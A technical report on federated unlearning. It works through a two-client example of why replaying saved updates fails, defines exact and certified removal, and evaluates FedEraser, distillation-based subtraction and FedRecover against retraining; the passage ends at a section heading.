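# Exact and approximate unlearning in federated learning, and the cost of storing client updates

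## Removing one participant from a jointly trained model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many participants that keep their data to themselves. Each participant, or client, trains on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines the changes and sends the improved model back. Google researchers designed the method for phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) aimed to learn from photos and typed messages without copying them to a data centre. Other holders of sensitive records have since adopted the method. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses of federated learning, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, a model that forecasts how much oxygen Covid-19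 patients will need, and models of loan default.

Federated unlearning tries to remove one client's influence from a model after training. The operator can retrain without the client, rebuild the model from saved updates, or alter the finished model until it behaves as if the client had never joined. Rebuilding by reapplying every saved update except the removed client's gives the wrong model, as a two-client example can show.

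### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues named their procedure federated averaging. Here $w_t$ denotes the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples.

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into batches and makes several passes over them, adjusting the parameters after every batch $b$ by the rule $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $\ell$ measures the model's error on the batch and $\eta$ sets the step size. The client finishes with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
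3. The client sends that version back.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving clients with more data more weight.

If every client takes part, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k^t, \qquad u_k^t = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

If only some clients participate, the weights cover only those clients. The second form is the useful one for unlearning because the server can store the client update $u_k^t$ for later use.

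Federated averaging has clients do more computation so that they communicate less. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and only while charging on unmetered Wi-Fi, so they had each client do more local work between exchanges. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every gradient step. They also designed the method for data that differ from client to client (non-IID data), since one person's messages look little like another's. They wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral" once the server has applied them. Unlearning methods that replay past updates depart from this design because they have to store those updates.

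### Why a client may have to come out

A client may be removed because it withdraws consent or because of problems with its data. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling researchers that certain participants no longer wanted their data used. Article 17 of the European Union's data-protection regulation gives many such requests legal force. An operator may also discover after training that a client's data were poisoned, meaning corrupted on purpose to damage the model, or that they were mistaken or out of date. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the FedEraser system, gives both kinds of reason. Ng and colleagues warn that a removal request can also be an attack, in which a malicious client tries to weaken the model, for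 example by taking away the classes of data the model most needs.

Deleting the client's files does not settle the matter, because the parameters already reflect them.

Client-level unlearning removes everything one client contributed, as when a hospital quits a consortium, while sample-level unlearning removes only some of a client's records, as when one of the hospital's patients withdraws. After a sample-level request, the client is still present and can help by training on its remaining data. After a client-level request, the client and its data may be gone. *SoK*, a systematic review of the field by Jeong, Ma and colleagues (2024), describes what each party has to work with. In the ordinary set-up, the server sees the shared model and every client's updates but no raw data. The departing client has its raw data but not the other clients' updates, and the remaining clients have only the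 shared model and their own updates.

### Two clients and one parameter

In a simple example, two clients, A and B, train a model with a single parameter $w$, starting at $w = 0$. A's data favour $w = 2$ and B's favour $w = 10$. In each round, each client's update is half the distance from the current $w$ to its own target, and the server adds the unweighted average of the two updates to $w$. The last two columns show A training alone.

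| Round | Shared $w$ at start | A's update | B's update | Shared $w$ at end | A alone: $w$ at start | A alone: update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −1.25 | 2.75 | 5.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The joint model reaches 5.25 after three rounds. B then asks to leave. Retraining from scratch on A alone gives 1.75, so a correct removal should give the same result.

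Suppose the server has kept every update and tries the shortcut of resetting the model to $w = 0$ and adding A's saved updates. This gives 1 − 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75, which has the wrong sign and is further from A's target than the untrained model was.

Each saved update is accurate for the model it was computed from, but without B the other clients would have received different models. In round 2, A received $w = 3$, which B had already pulled past A's target, so A's update lowered $w$. Without B, A would have received $w = 1$, and its update would have raised it. Liu and colleagues, in the FedEraser paper, call this the "forward coupling of information in parameter updates". Every round starts from a model that contains information about all the clients, including the removed one, and the other clients' next updates depend on that model. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues,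 2023) describes the same effect as knowledge permeation. Leaving out B's updates therefore does not remove B's effect on A's updates.

The size of the error follows from the table. At the start of the three rounds, the shared model is 0, 2 and 3 higher than the model A would have had alone. Each of A's saved updates is too low by half that gap, or 0, 1 and 1.5. These errors add up to 2.5, the full difference between −0.75 and 1.75. The first update has no error because B has not yet influenced the starting model. In general, the saved updates are free of this error up to and including the first round in which the removed client took part.

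In this example, the error grows with more rounds. As the joint model settles near 6, midway between the two targets, A's update settles near −2 per round. After ten rounds, naive replay gives about −14, while retraining gives almost exactly 2. Saving the shared models 0, 3 and 4.5 alongside the updates does not help by itself, because the server needs the updates A would make from $w = 1$ and $w = 1.5$, and A never trained there. Those updates have to be computed afresh or estimated, and replay systems differ mainly in how they do this. FedEraser, for instance, has the remaining clients do a little new training to correct the direction of their saved updates.

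The error from naive replay depends on how much the clients disagree. If B's target had also been 2, A's saved updates would have been 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and replay would have ended at 1.75. This is one reason removal is harder with non-IID data, which are the norm in federated learning.

The same failure appears in a milder form in real networks. Liu and colleagues compared naive replay, which they called FedAccum, with retraining and with their own corrected replay, using 20 clients. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, naive replay needed no client training, so it took 0.13 seconds, compared with about 3,000 for retraining. Its test accuracy was 0.408, while corrected replay reached 0.562, about half a percent short of retraining. On an easier task, sorting shoppers by purchase history, naive replay lost much less accuracy, reaching 0.913 compared with 0.949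 for retraining. A good score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a replay method has dealt with forward coupling.

### Exact, approximate and certified removal

In the example, retraining always gives 1.75, so any other answer is wrong. Real training is random because the server samples clients and the clients shuffle their batches, so two retrainings on the same data end with different parameters. A sensible definition of unlearning therefore has to compare the probability of each possible model after unlearning with its probability after retraining.

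Ginart and colleagues did this for ordinary, centralised training. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a learning algorithm $A$ produces from a dataset $D$, let $D_{-i}$ be the dataset without record $i$, and let $R_A$ be the removal procedure. Removal is exact if

$$R_A(D, A(D), i) \stackrel{d}{=} A(D_{-i}),$$

where the sign means "has the same probability distribution as". Two models drawn from the two sides need not match. What must match is the chance of getting any given model. If training involves no randomness, the condition reduces to getting the same parameters. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) offers a guarantee of that simple kind, for a model whose only trainable part is a regression layer.

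The definition is relative to the learning algorithm $A$, so a designer may change how the model trains to make removal easier, then compare the result with retraining under the changed procedure. The removal can be exact even if the model is less accurate than one trained by ordinary federated averaging. For example, a learner that ignored its data could remove a participant exactly with no work. Exact removal also does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that even an operation that published the whole dataset could satisfy the definition.

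Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, carried the definition over to federated learning, with one version for removing a sample and one for removing a client. Let $L$ be the learning algorithm, $U$ the removal procedure, $C$ the set of clients and $C'$ the same set without client $c$. Client-level removal is exact if, for every event $E$,

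$$P\big(L(D(C')) \in E\big) = P\big(U(L(D(C)),\, D(c)) \in E\big).$$

In their version, $L$ outputs both the model and an internal state, which holds whatever the procedure has saved, such as earlier models, the batches used and the lists of sampled clients. The event $E$ ranges over pairs of model and state, so both must look as they would after retraining. Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026) require the same in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*.

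Not every definition requires that much. Ginart and colleagues let the "model" include saved metadata, so what their condition covers depends on what one counts as part of the model. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) distinguishes guarantees that cover only the model the operator publishes from those that cover the operator's entire internal state. It calls the second kind "perfect", which is confusing because the guarantee still requires only closeness, not equality.

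In the two-client example, suppose the server retrains on A, publishes 1.75, and deletes B's three saved updates but keeps A's old ones. The model is then exact, but the saved state is not, even though it contains nothing B sent. A's old third update, −1.25, is half the distance from the shared model to A's target, so anyone who knows that target can work out that the shared model stood at 4.5, far above anything A would have reached alone. A thief who copied the server's disk would learn something about B, and any later removal that started from those records might also use information about B. A guarantee meant to hold over a long series of requests therefore needs to cover the saved state as well. Below, exact removal means equality of distribution for the model, and a guarantee that also covers the saved state counts as stronger.

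Approximate unlearning aims only to come close to the retrained model. Ginart and colleagues suggest bounding the distance between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models. Many federated methods prove no bound and offer only experiments, and Tao and colleagues criticize most earlier work for this. Some definitions require only that the two models behave alike. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), for example, requires their outputs to be similar on a measure such as accuracy. Two models can meet this requirement and still have quite different parameters.

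Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proven limit. The usual form comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. Neel and colleagues call two random outcomes $X$ and $Y$ $(\epsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(X \in S) \le e^{\epsilon} P(Y \in S) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y \in S) \le e^{\epsilon} P(X \in S) + \delta .$$

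Here $X$ is the model after removal and $Y$ the retrained one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a result that retraining produces 10% of the time can occur at most about 11% of the time after removal. With $\epsilon = 3$, a result with a 1% chance can rise to about 20%, so the strength of a certificate depends on its values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. For any other values, as Yin and colleagues stress, a certificate does not establish equality. Certification also calls for randomness. If removal always produced −0.75 and retraining always produced 1.75, a single observation would tell them apart, and the same would be true of any two fixed values, however close. Certified methods therefore usually add noise to the parameters.

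### Whether replay counts as exact

Writers disagree about whether replay is exact or approximate unlearning. Zhang, in *A Comprehensive Investigation of Federated Unlearning*, lists FedEraser among the exact methods, under the heading "Snapshot and Reconstruction". Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning*, list it among the approximate ones, together with FedRecover, which estimates the remaining clients' updates from stored history. Tao and colleagues also describe FedEraser's reconstruction as approximate, and Yin and colleagues classify all gradient-calibration methods as approximate.

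Sources disagree about whether replay is exact unlearning because some classify methods by procedure and others by result. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) classifies by procedure, defining exact unlearning as retraining on the reduced dataset and approximate unlearning as modifying the existing model. By that definition replay looks exact, because it discards the finished model, starts again from the initial one, and never applies the removed client's updates. A 2024 survey, *Federated Unlearning*, accordingly describes FedEraser as a form of retraining that stored updates speed up. Judged by result, replay is exact only if the rebuilt model follows the same distribution as the retrained model, and forward coupling is the reason to expect that it does not. Liu and colleagues say that their correction approximates the direction the updates would have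 taken without the removed client.

A departing client cares about the resulting model, and most of the literature judges unlearning methods by it. The rest of this report therefore treats replay as approximate, with or without correction, unless a proof shows that it is exact.

### What removal costs

Retraining without the participant needs no stored history and is exact by definition. It is resource-intensive, so other methods shift the burden among four categories.

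Each client update is as large as the model, so a server that keeps every update stores the equivalent of one copy of the model per participating client per round. One of the small image networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, or about 6.7 MB at four bytes each. With twenty clients participating in each of a hundred rounds, the stored updates would take up about 13 GB. Large models are thousands of times bigger than this network.

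Client computing is the training that the remaining clients must repeat. They did not cause the removal, and some may have gone offline or left since. Communication is the traffic this creates. In each repeated round, each client usually downloads a model and uploads an update over the same slow links that federated averaging tries to use less. Ng and colleagues note that corrective updates and recovery rounds add to this traffic.

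After a removal, the model may be less accurate than one retrained without that participant. If the operator changed the training procedure to make later removals easier, the model may also be less accurate before anyone asks to leave.

### How researchers test a removal

When there is no proof that a removal worked, researchers run experiments on the finished model. These experiments examine individual models, so they cannot show that two distributions are equal, but they can reveal a removal that has clearly failed. Three such experiments are common in the literature.

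The simplest test of unlearning compares the model's accuracy on the removed client's records with that of a model retrained without them. The retrained model is the right reference because a model can classify images it has never seen. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the retrained model still classified 57.7% of the removed client's images correctly.

A membership inference test uses a model's outputs to predict whether given records were in its training data. The test works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, and the tester usually trains a second model to detect this difference. After a good removal, the test should do no better on the removed records than it would against a model retrained without them.

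To test removal with a backdoor, the tester adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of a client's training images and gives those images a false label, so that the trained model mislabels any image with the patch. The tester then removes the client and measures how often the patch still causes the false label. If this happens much more often than in a model retrained without the client, some of the client's influence remains.

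## FedEraser: replaying saved updates with corrected directions

FedEraser corrects the saved updates before replaying them. It takes the size of each step from the saved update and the direction from brief new training on the model being rebuilt. Liu and colleagues present the method as using server storage to reduce rebuilding time.

### What the server and the clients do

During ordinary training, the server saves each client's update and the round number every $\Delta t$ rounds, starting with the first. With a retention interval of $\Delta t = 2$, it saves the updates from rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on. The clients train as usual.

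When client $c$ leaves, the server goes back to the initial model and works through the saved rounds in order.

1. It sends the current rebuilt model to the remaining clients.
2. Each remaining client $k$ trains that model on its own data, with fewer passes than in the original training, and returns a fresh update $\hat u_k^t$.
3. The server stretches or shrinks the fresh update to the length of the saved one, $u_k^t$:

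$$\tilde u_k^t = \|u_k^t\| \, \frac{\hat u_k^t}{\|\hat u_k^t\|} .$$

4. It averages the corrected updates with the usual weights and adds the average to the rebuilt model.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the fraction is a vector of length one in the direction of the fresh update. Liu and colleagues reason that an update's length shows how far the parameters need to move and its direction shows where. A short run of training moves the model only a little, so FedEraser uses the saved update's length instead. The first saved round needs no fresh training, because the removed client had not yet affected the initial model.

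The published formula for step 4 contains an extra factor of $1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of clients. With 20 clients, this factor would make every step 19 times smaller. It is probably a mistake, because the authors describe the operation as the ordinary weighted average of federated learning.

The expected speed-up follows from counting passes over the data. Suppose the original training took $E$ rounds, with $E_{loc}$ local passes per client in each. Retraining costs every remaining client $E \cdot E_{loc}$ passes. FedEraser visits only $E/\Delta t$ rounds and uses $r E_{loc}$ passes in each, where $r$ is the calibration ratio. The saving is

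$$\frac{E \cdot E_{loc}}{(E/\Delta t)\cdot r E_{loc}} = \frac{\Delta t}{r},$$

which is 4 for $\Delta t = 2$ and $r = 0.5$.

That figure covers computing only. In each saved round, every client still does one download and one upload, however briefly it trains, so traffic falls only by a factor of $\Delta t$. Wang, Liu and Zuccon (2024), in *How to Forget Clients in Federated Online Learning to Rank?*, derive both the computing and traffic savings for a version of FedEraser they built for search engines. On slow links, where transfers take most of the time, the real speed-up at these settings would be closer to 2 than to 4.

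### A and B again

With $\Delta t = 1$, the server has A's three saved updates of 1, −0.5 and −1.25, and A is still there to train.

| Round | Rebuilt $w$ at start | A's saved update | Direction of A's fresh update | Corrected update | Rebuilt $w$ at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | up | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.25 | up | 1.25 | 2.75 |

The method ends at 2.75, against 1.75 for retraining and −0.75 for naive replay. Every step now goes in the right direction, but the last one is far too long. Training on A alone would have moved the model by 0.25 in round 3, but the saved update has length 1.25 because B had pulled the shared model to 4.5, well past A's target of 2. B therefore still affects the lengths of the steps, though not their directions. Wang and colleagues likewise note that, in theory, a removed client still influences the general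 method through the saved updates, though more weakly.

In a longer run of ten rounds, naive replay drifts to about −14, while FedEraser ends at about 1 after being at about 3 a round earlier. A's saved updates approach a length of 2, so the rebuilt model keeps stepping back and forth across A's target, and its error stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. A single parameter is a harsh test because a direction in one dimension is only a sign, but the cause of the overshoot is present in any number of dimensions.

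More calibration training would not remove it. FedEraser does not become plain retraining when $r = 1$ under Liu and colleagues' own formula, although they write that it does. Even if A trains for its full number of passes, the server rescales the result to the saved length, so the example still ends at 2.75. FedEraser would match retraining only if the server also kept every round and discarded the saved lengths, and then it would not need the history.

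### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues simulated 20 clients on one workstation with a single graphics card, using $\Delta t = 2$ and $r = 0.5$. They trained a small network on each of four datasets: census records (Adult), to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year; shopping histories (Purchase); handwritten digits (MNIST); and CIFAR-10 images. The largest network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers.

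| Dataset | FedEraser test accuracy | Gap to retraining (points) | Retraining time (s) | FedEraser time (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.853 | 0.8 | 169 | 50 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 0.986 | 0.5 | 1,080 | 223 | 4.8 |
| Purchase | 0.943 | 0.6 | 375 | 92 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.562 | 0.5 | 3,010 | 751 | 4.0 |

The speed-ups sit close to the predicted 4, and on CIFAR-10 the correction recovers nearly all the accuracy that uncorrected replay (FedAccum) lost.

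The FedEraser paper also measured the angle between the last layer of each rebuilt model and that of the retrained model on Adult. The mean was 3.99 degrees for FedEraser and 10.56 degrees for uncorrected replay. This is direct evidence that the fresh directions help, although it comes from one layer of a two-layer network on one of the easier datasets.

They then ran a membership inference test on the removed client's records and scored it by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the attack finds more training records and raises fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-10 the attack scored 0.951 against the original model and 0.629 against FedEraser's, about 0.02 lower than against the retrained model. On Adult it scored 0.714 against the original model, 0.563 against FedEraser's and 0.571 against the retrained one. By this test, the rebuilt models leak no more about the removed records than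 retrained models do. However, they trained the attack on the original model's outputs, and an attacker who adapted it to the rebuilt model might do better.

The evidence that FedEraser removes a client's influence is mixed on CIFAR-10. Once the influence is gone, a model's loss on the removed client's data should rise to the level of the retrained model. The loss was 0.012 for the original model, 0.020 for FedEraser and 0.035 for the retrained model. Liu and colleagues count FedEraser's lower loss in its favour, but a lower loss on data the model should have forgotten would be expected if some influence remained, and 0.020 is closer to the original value than to the retrained one. Accuracy on the same data suggests the opposite, since FedEraser's was 0.556, below the retrained model's 0.577.

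### The retention interval

A larger $\Delta t$ saves storage, computing and traffic, but it also gives the rebuilt model fewer steps. With $\Delta t = 10$, the model takes a tenth of the original number of steps, each about the same size as before, because FedEraser does not enlarge them to make up for the rounds it skips.

Wang and colleagues report the cleaner measurements. They trained a linear model that ranks search results, using ten clients, 10,000 rounds and five local steps per round, and had the clients store their own updates. Removing an honest client had no visible effect, because rankers trained with nine and ten honest clients were indistinguishable. So they made the tenth client send sabotaged updates, computed from its local model multiplied by −2, and checked whether unlearning undid the harm. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which is based on the order of the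 top ten results and has a maximum of 1. The figures below come from MSLR-WEB10k, a collection of 10,000 search queries, with simulated users who click almost indiscriminately. Retraining scored 0.436.

| $\Delta t$ | Local steps per round | Saving in client computing | Saving in traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6.25× | 5× | 0.429 |
| 20 | 4 | 25× | 20× | 0.389 |
| 5 | 1 | 25× | 5× | 0.393 |
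| 20 | 1 | 100× | 20× | 0.332 |

The middle two rows cut computing equally and lose about the same quality, but the first needs a quarter as much traffic as the second. An operator whose clients have slow connections would do better to skip rounds than to shorten them. The loss in quality depends on the data. With users who click reliably, on a smaller collection called MQ2007, the score fell only from 0.514 to 0.511 as $\Delta t$ rose from 5 to 20 with four local steps, and retraining scored 0.513. All of these clients had similar data, which makes replay easier.

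Liu and colleagues varied the interval $\Delta t$ from 1 to 10. Accuracy on the removed client's data rose with the interval, and they suggested that a long interval leaves part of that client's influence in the model. The Adult results support this slightly, since accuracy on the removed data rose from 83.8% to 84.4% while test accuracy fell by 0.21 points. On Purchase, accuracy on the removed data rose from 81.3% to 93.7%, but test accuracy rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model probably just became more accurate overall. Retraining scored 95.2% on the removed Purchase data in the main experiment, so by that measure the longer interval brought the model closer to a retrained one.

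Shorter calibration training left clearer signs of the removed client's influence. On Purchase, as $r$ rose from 0.1 to 1, accuracy on that client's data fell by 5.2 points while test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.2%. Too little fresh training seems to correct the update directions only partly.

### Where the evidence is thin

The paper's figures do not agree across its experiments. FedEraser's CIFAR-10 accuracy is 56.2% with 20 clients in the main test, but 32.4% with five clients and about 25% with 25 in the experiment that varies the number of clients. On Purchase, the main test gives 94.3% at $\Delta t = 2$, higher than any figure reported for the interval experiment at $\Delta t = 1$ or 10. On Adult, FedEraser took 36.7 seconds at $\Delta t = 1$ in one experiment and 49.7 seconds at $\Delta t = 2$ in another, although the larger interval should be faster. The training settings must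 have differed, so only comparisons within one experiment are safe.

Increasing the number of clients from five to 25 lowered test accuracy by 1.8 points on Purchase and 7.2 points on CIFAR-10. Federations of phones can have thousands of clients, far more than in the paper's experiments.

FedEraser also needs the remaining clients to be reachable and to still have their training data. Devices with little storage may delete their data soon after training, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that operators can find it hard to recall clients that have dropped out. If a remaining client is gone, the server has the lengths of that client's saved updates but cannot get corrected directions for them.

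### Subtracting the client and repairing the model

Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, took the remaining clients out of the work altogether. Their server subtracts the departing client's saved updates from the finished model. With $N$ equally weighted clients,

$$w' = w_{final} - \frac{1}{N} \sum_t u_c^t .$$

This treats client $c$ as though it had stayed in the federation and sent zeros. The authors considered averaging over the other $N-1$ clients instead, but rejected that because it would scale up those clients' updates even in rounds where client $c$ had contributed almost nothing.

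In the example, B's saved updates are 5, 3.5 and 2.75, which add up to 11.25. Subtracting half of that, 5.625, from 5.25 gives −0.375, which is half the naive replay result. Once the server has removed B's updates, the remaining model consists of A's old updates at half weight, which still contain the error from forward coupling. Wu and colleagues recognise this error, which they call skew, and their experiments show its size in real networks. They used ten clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five for a set of German traffic signs. In each case the departing client had planted a backdoor.

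| Dataset | Measure | Original model | After subtraction | After repair | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | test accuracy | 98.0% | 52.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| | backdoor success | 99.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | test accuracy | 80.8% | 10.0% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| | backdoor success | 99.4% | 0% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Traffic signs | test accuracy | 93.0% | 3.9% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| | backdoor success | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

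On CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, subtraction leaves a model that does no better than guessing. The repair uses knowledge distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the student is the damaged model and the teacher is the old global model. The server feeds unlabelled examples to both and adjusts the student until its class probabilities match. It computes the probability of class $i$ from the model's raw scores $z$ as

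$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature $T$ spreads the probability over more classes, so the student also learns, for instance, that a particular 7 looks somewhat like a 1.

The teacher is the model from which the client wanted to be removed, so the student can relearn the client's influence from it. In the example, a student that matched the old model perfectly would return to 5.25, with B's influence fully restored. Wu and colleagues answer that a backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears, so a teacher working on clean images does not pass it on. Their backdoor results support this, but the argument covers only influence that does not affect the teacher's outputs on clean examples. A departing hospital's influence is usually ordinary knowledge, such as how to recognise a condition that few other hospitals see, and the teacher passes this on whenever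 the server's examples involve it.

In a later paper from the same group, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues ran one comparison in which they skipped the subtraction and trained a randomly initialised student with the old model as its teacher. The student reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, the same as the full method, and 78.6% on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, compared with 84.8% for the full method. Most of the accuracy can therefore come from the old model alone. They also point out that the server need not save individual updates, because one running sum per client is enough for the subtraction. They tested non-IID data only on MNIST, where the repaired model's backdoor success rate stayed below 0.2%.

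Distillation also needs suitable data on the server. In the 2022 experiments, the unlabelled images came from the same collections as the clients' images, and there were as many of them as one client held. Many federations exist because no central party has such data. FedEraser doesn't need it and doesn't use the old model's outputs, so the removed client's leftover influence comes only through the stored update lengths and imperfect directions.

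### How FedEraser fares as a baseline

Researchers who propose newer methods often compare them with FedEraser, using harder tests than the original paper did. In *FedCARE*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) used ten clients with strongly non-IID data. For the two harder datasets in the table below, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained ResNet-18, a much deeper network than any in the FedEraser paper. A membership inference score of 50% means the attacker is guessing.

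| Dataset | Test accuracy: retrained / FedEraser | Membership inference: retrained / FedEraser | Time (s): retrained / FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1% / 94.4% | 50.2% / 56.2% | 2,441 / 632 |
| SVHN | 86.4% / 86.2% | 50.1% / 58.4% | 7,565 / 1,420 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.4% / 77.6% | 50.3% / 57.3% | 7,892 / 1,466 |

The speed-up holds, at 3.9 to 5.4 times, and accuracy falls slightly on two datasets and by 2.8 points on the third. The privacy results are worse than in the original paper. On models where the attacker does no better than guessing after retraining, it beats guessing by six to eight points after FedEraser. In a separate backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 12.56% of the time after FedEraser and never after retraining. Given the two-client example, we would expect this when clients' data differ so much. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which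 took 125 seconds on CIFAR-10, and they may have tuned FedEraser less carefully than their own.

*Image Feature Fusion-based Federated Client Unlearning (FCU)* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on medical images. FedEraser reached 84.32% accuracy in 906 seconds, while retraining reached 85.52% in 2,873 seconds. FedEraser's error on the removed client's data was 15.29%, three points above the retrained model's. Its model was somewhat worse than the retrained one on both measures, with no sign that it retained the client's influence.

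Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did not run FedEraser in *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, but they object that it makes every remaining client compute and communicate when one client leaves. This objection would apply even if the rebuilt model were perfect. In a consortium of twenty hospitals, a hospital that stays would have to do this work each time another leaves.

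## FedRecover: estimating the missing updates on the server

FedEraser needs every remaining client to train again in each saved round. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) moves most of this work to the server, which estimates the update each client would have sent and contacts the clients in only about one round in nine. However, the server has to save every client update and shared model from every round, which took up to 200 GB in the paper's experiments.

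Cao and colleagues built FedRecover to recover from poisoning. Detecting malicious clients requires observing their updates for some time, so the attackers have often damaged the model before the server identifies them. The server usually cannot tell when the attack began, so it cannot return to an earlier clean model. FedRecover drops the detected clients, goes back to the initial model and rebuilds it round by round. The procedure works the same way for honest clients, and Cao and colleagues suggest using it when clients leave over privacy concerns.

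### Correcting a saved update

FedRecover corrects each saved update for the gap between the model the client computed it from and the rebuilt model. Its clients send gradients, which point in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and the server subtracts the combined gradient multiplied by a step size $\eta$. Let $\bar w_t$ be the shared model in round $t$ of the original training, $\bar g_t^i$ the gradient that client $i$ sent in that round, and $\hat w_t$ the rebuilt model in the same round. The estimated gradient is

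$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t),$$

or the saved update plus the curvature times the difference between the new model and the old one. The curvature $H_t^i$ is a matrix that describes how the client's gradient changes as each parameter changes. If $H_t^i$ is the average curvature along the straight line between the two models, the formula is exact for any loss whose gradient varies smoothly. The difficulty is finding $H_t^i$.

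The server cannot compute the curvature directly because it lacks the client's data. The matrix would also be very large, since the network of 1.66 million parameters mentioned earlier would need about 2.8 trillion entries for each client in each round.

FedRecover uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique that approximates curvature from a few observations. Whenever a client computes a fresh gradient, the server calculates how much it differs from the gradient the client sent in the same round of the original training. The server also calculates the difference between the rebuilt model and that round's original model. Together, these two differences measure the curvature along one direction. L-BFGS combines the latest pairs of differences into an approximate curvature matrix that agrees with the newest pair and assumes uniform curvature in directions that no pair covers. The server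 computes the product $H_t^i(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$ directly from the pairs, without writing out the matrix.

Cao and colleagues keep only two pairs per client, so most of the curvature is a guess. The approach can still work because the gap between the two models probably changes little from round to round, so it stays close to the directions the server has just measured. Each client needs its own approximation, because the rebuilt model did little better than random guessing when they tried one shared matrix for all clients.

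*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) had already used this kind of correction for models trained in one place. Its version for general models, including neural networks, also checks whether the loss curves upwards between the old and new parameters. If it does not, the algorithm takes an exact step and discards that measurement. FedRecover has no such check and limits the size of its estimates instead.

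### A and B with the true curvature

In the two-client example, A's update falls by 0.5 whenever $w$ rises by 1, so the curvature is −0.5. (The sign is negative because the server adds the updates in this example, whereas it subtracts gradients.)

| Round | Rebuilt $w$ at start | Original $w$ at start | A's saved update | Correction | Estimate | Rebuilt $w$ at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
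| 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 × (1 − 3) = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 × (1.5 − 4.5) = 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

Every estimate equals the update A would have sent if it had trained alone, so the result is exactly 1.75, the same as retraining would give. The server can find the slope by asking A for one fresh update in round 2. It could also find the slope without contacting A, since A's saved updates fell from 1 to −0.5 as the shared model rose from 0 to 3.

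This works because A's update is a linear function of the parameter, so its slope is the same everywhere. The same is true of linear regression with squared error. If clients compute their gradients on all their data instead of random batches, saved history can reproduce retraining exactly. For a model with $d$ parameters, determining the curvature completely requires saved updates from at least $d+1$ sufficiently different models.

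Neural networks don't meet the condition because their curvature changes from place to place. Suppose A's update were $(2-w)^3/8$, which still pulls $w$ towards 2, while B's rule stayed the same. The shared model would then start its three rounds at 0, 3 and about 4.69. In round 2 the server gets an exact update from A and measures a slope of −0.125 between $w = 1$ and $w = 3$. In round 3 the rebuilt model is at 1.125 and A's saved update is −2.43. The server estimates −2.43 + 0.45 = −1.98, but A would have sent 0.08. The average slope between 1.125 and 4.69 is about −0.70, more than five times as steep as the slope the server used.

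Some networks don't meet even the smoothness condition that the formula assumes. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, has a gradient that jumps. Cao and colleagues used such a network in one of their experiments.

### Four safeguards

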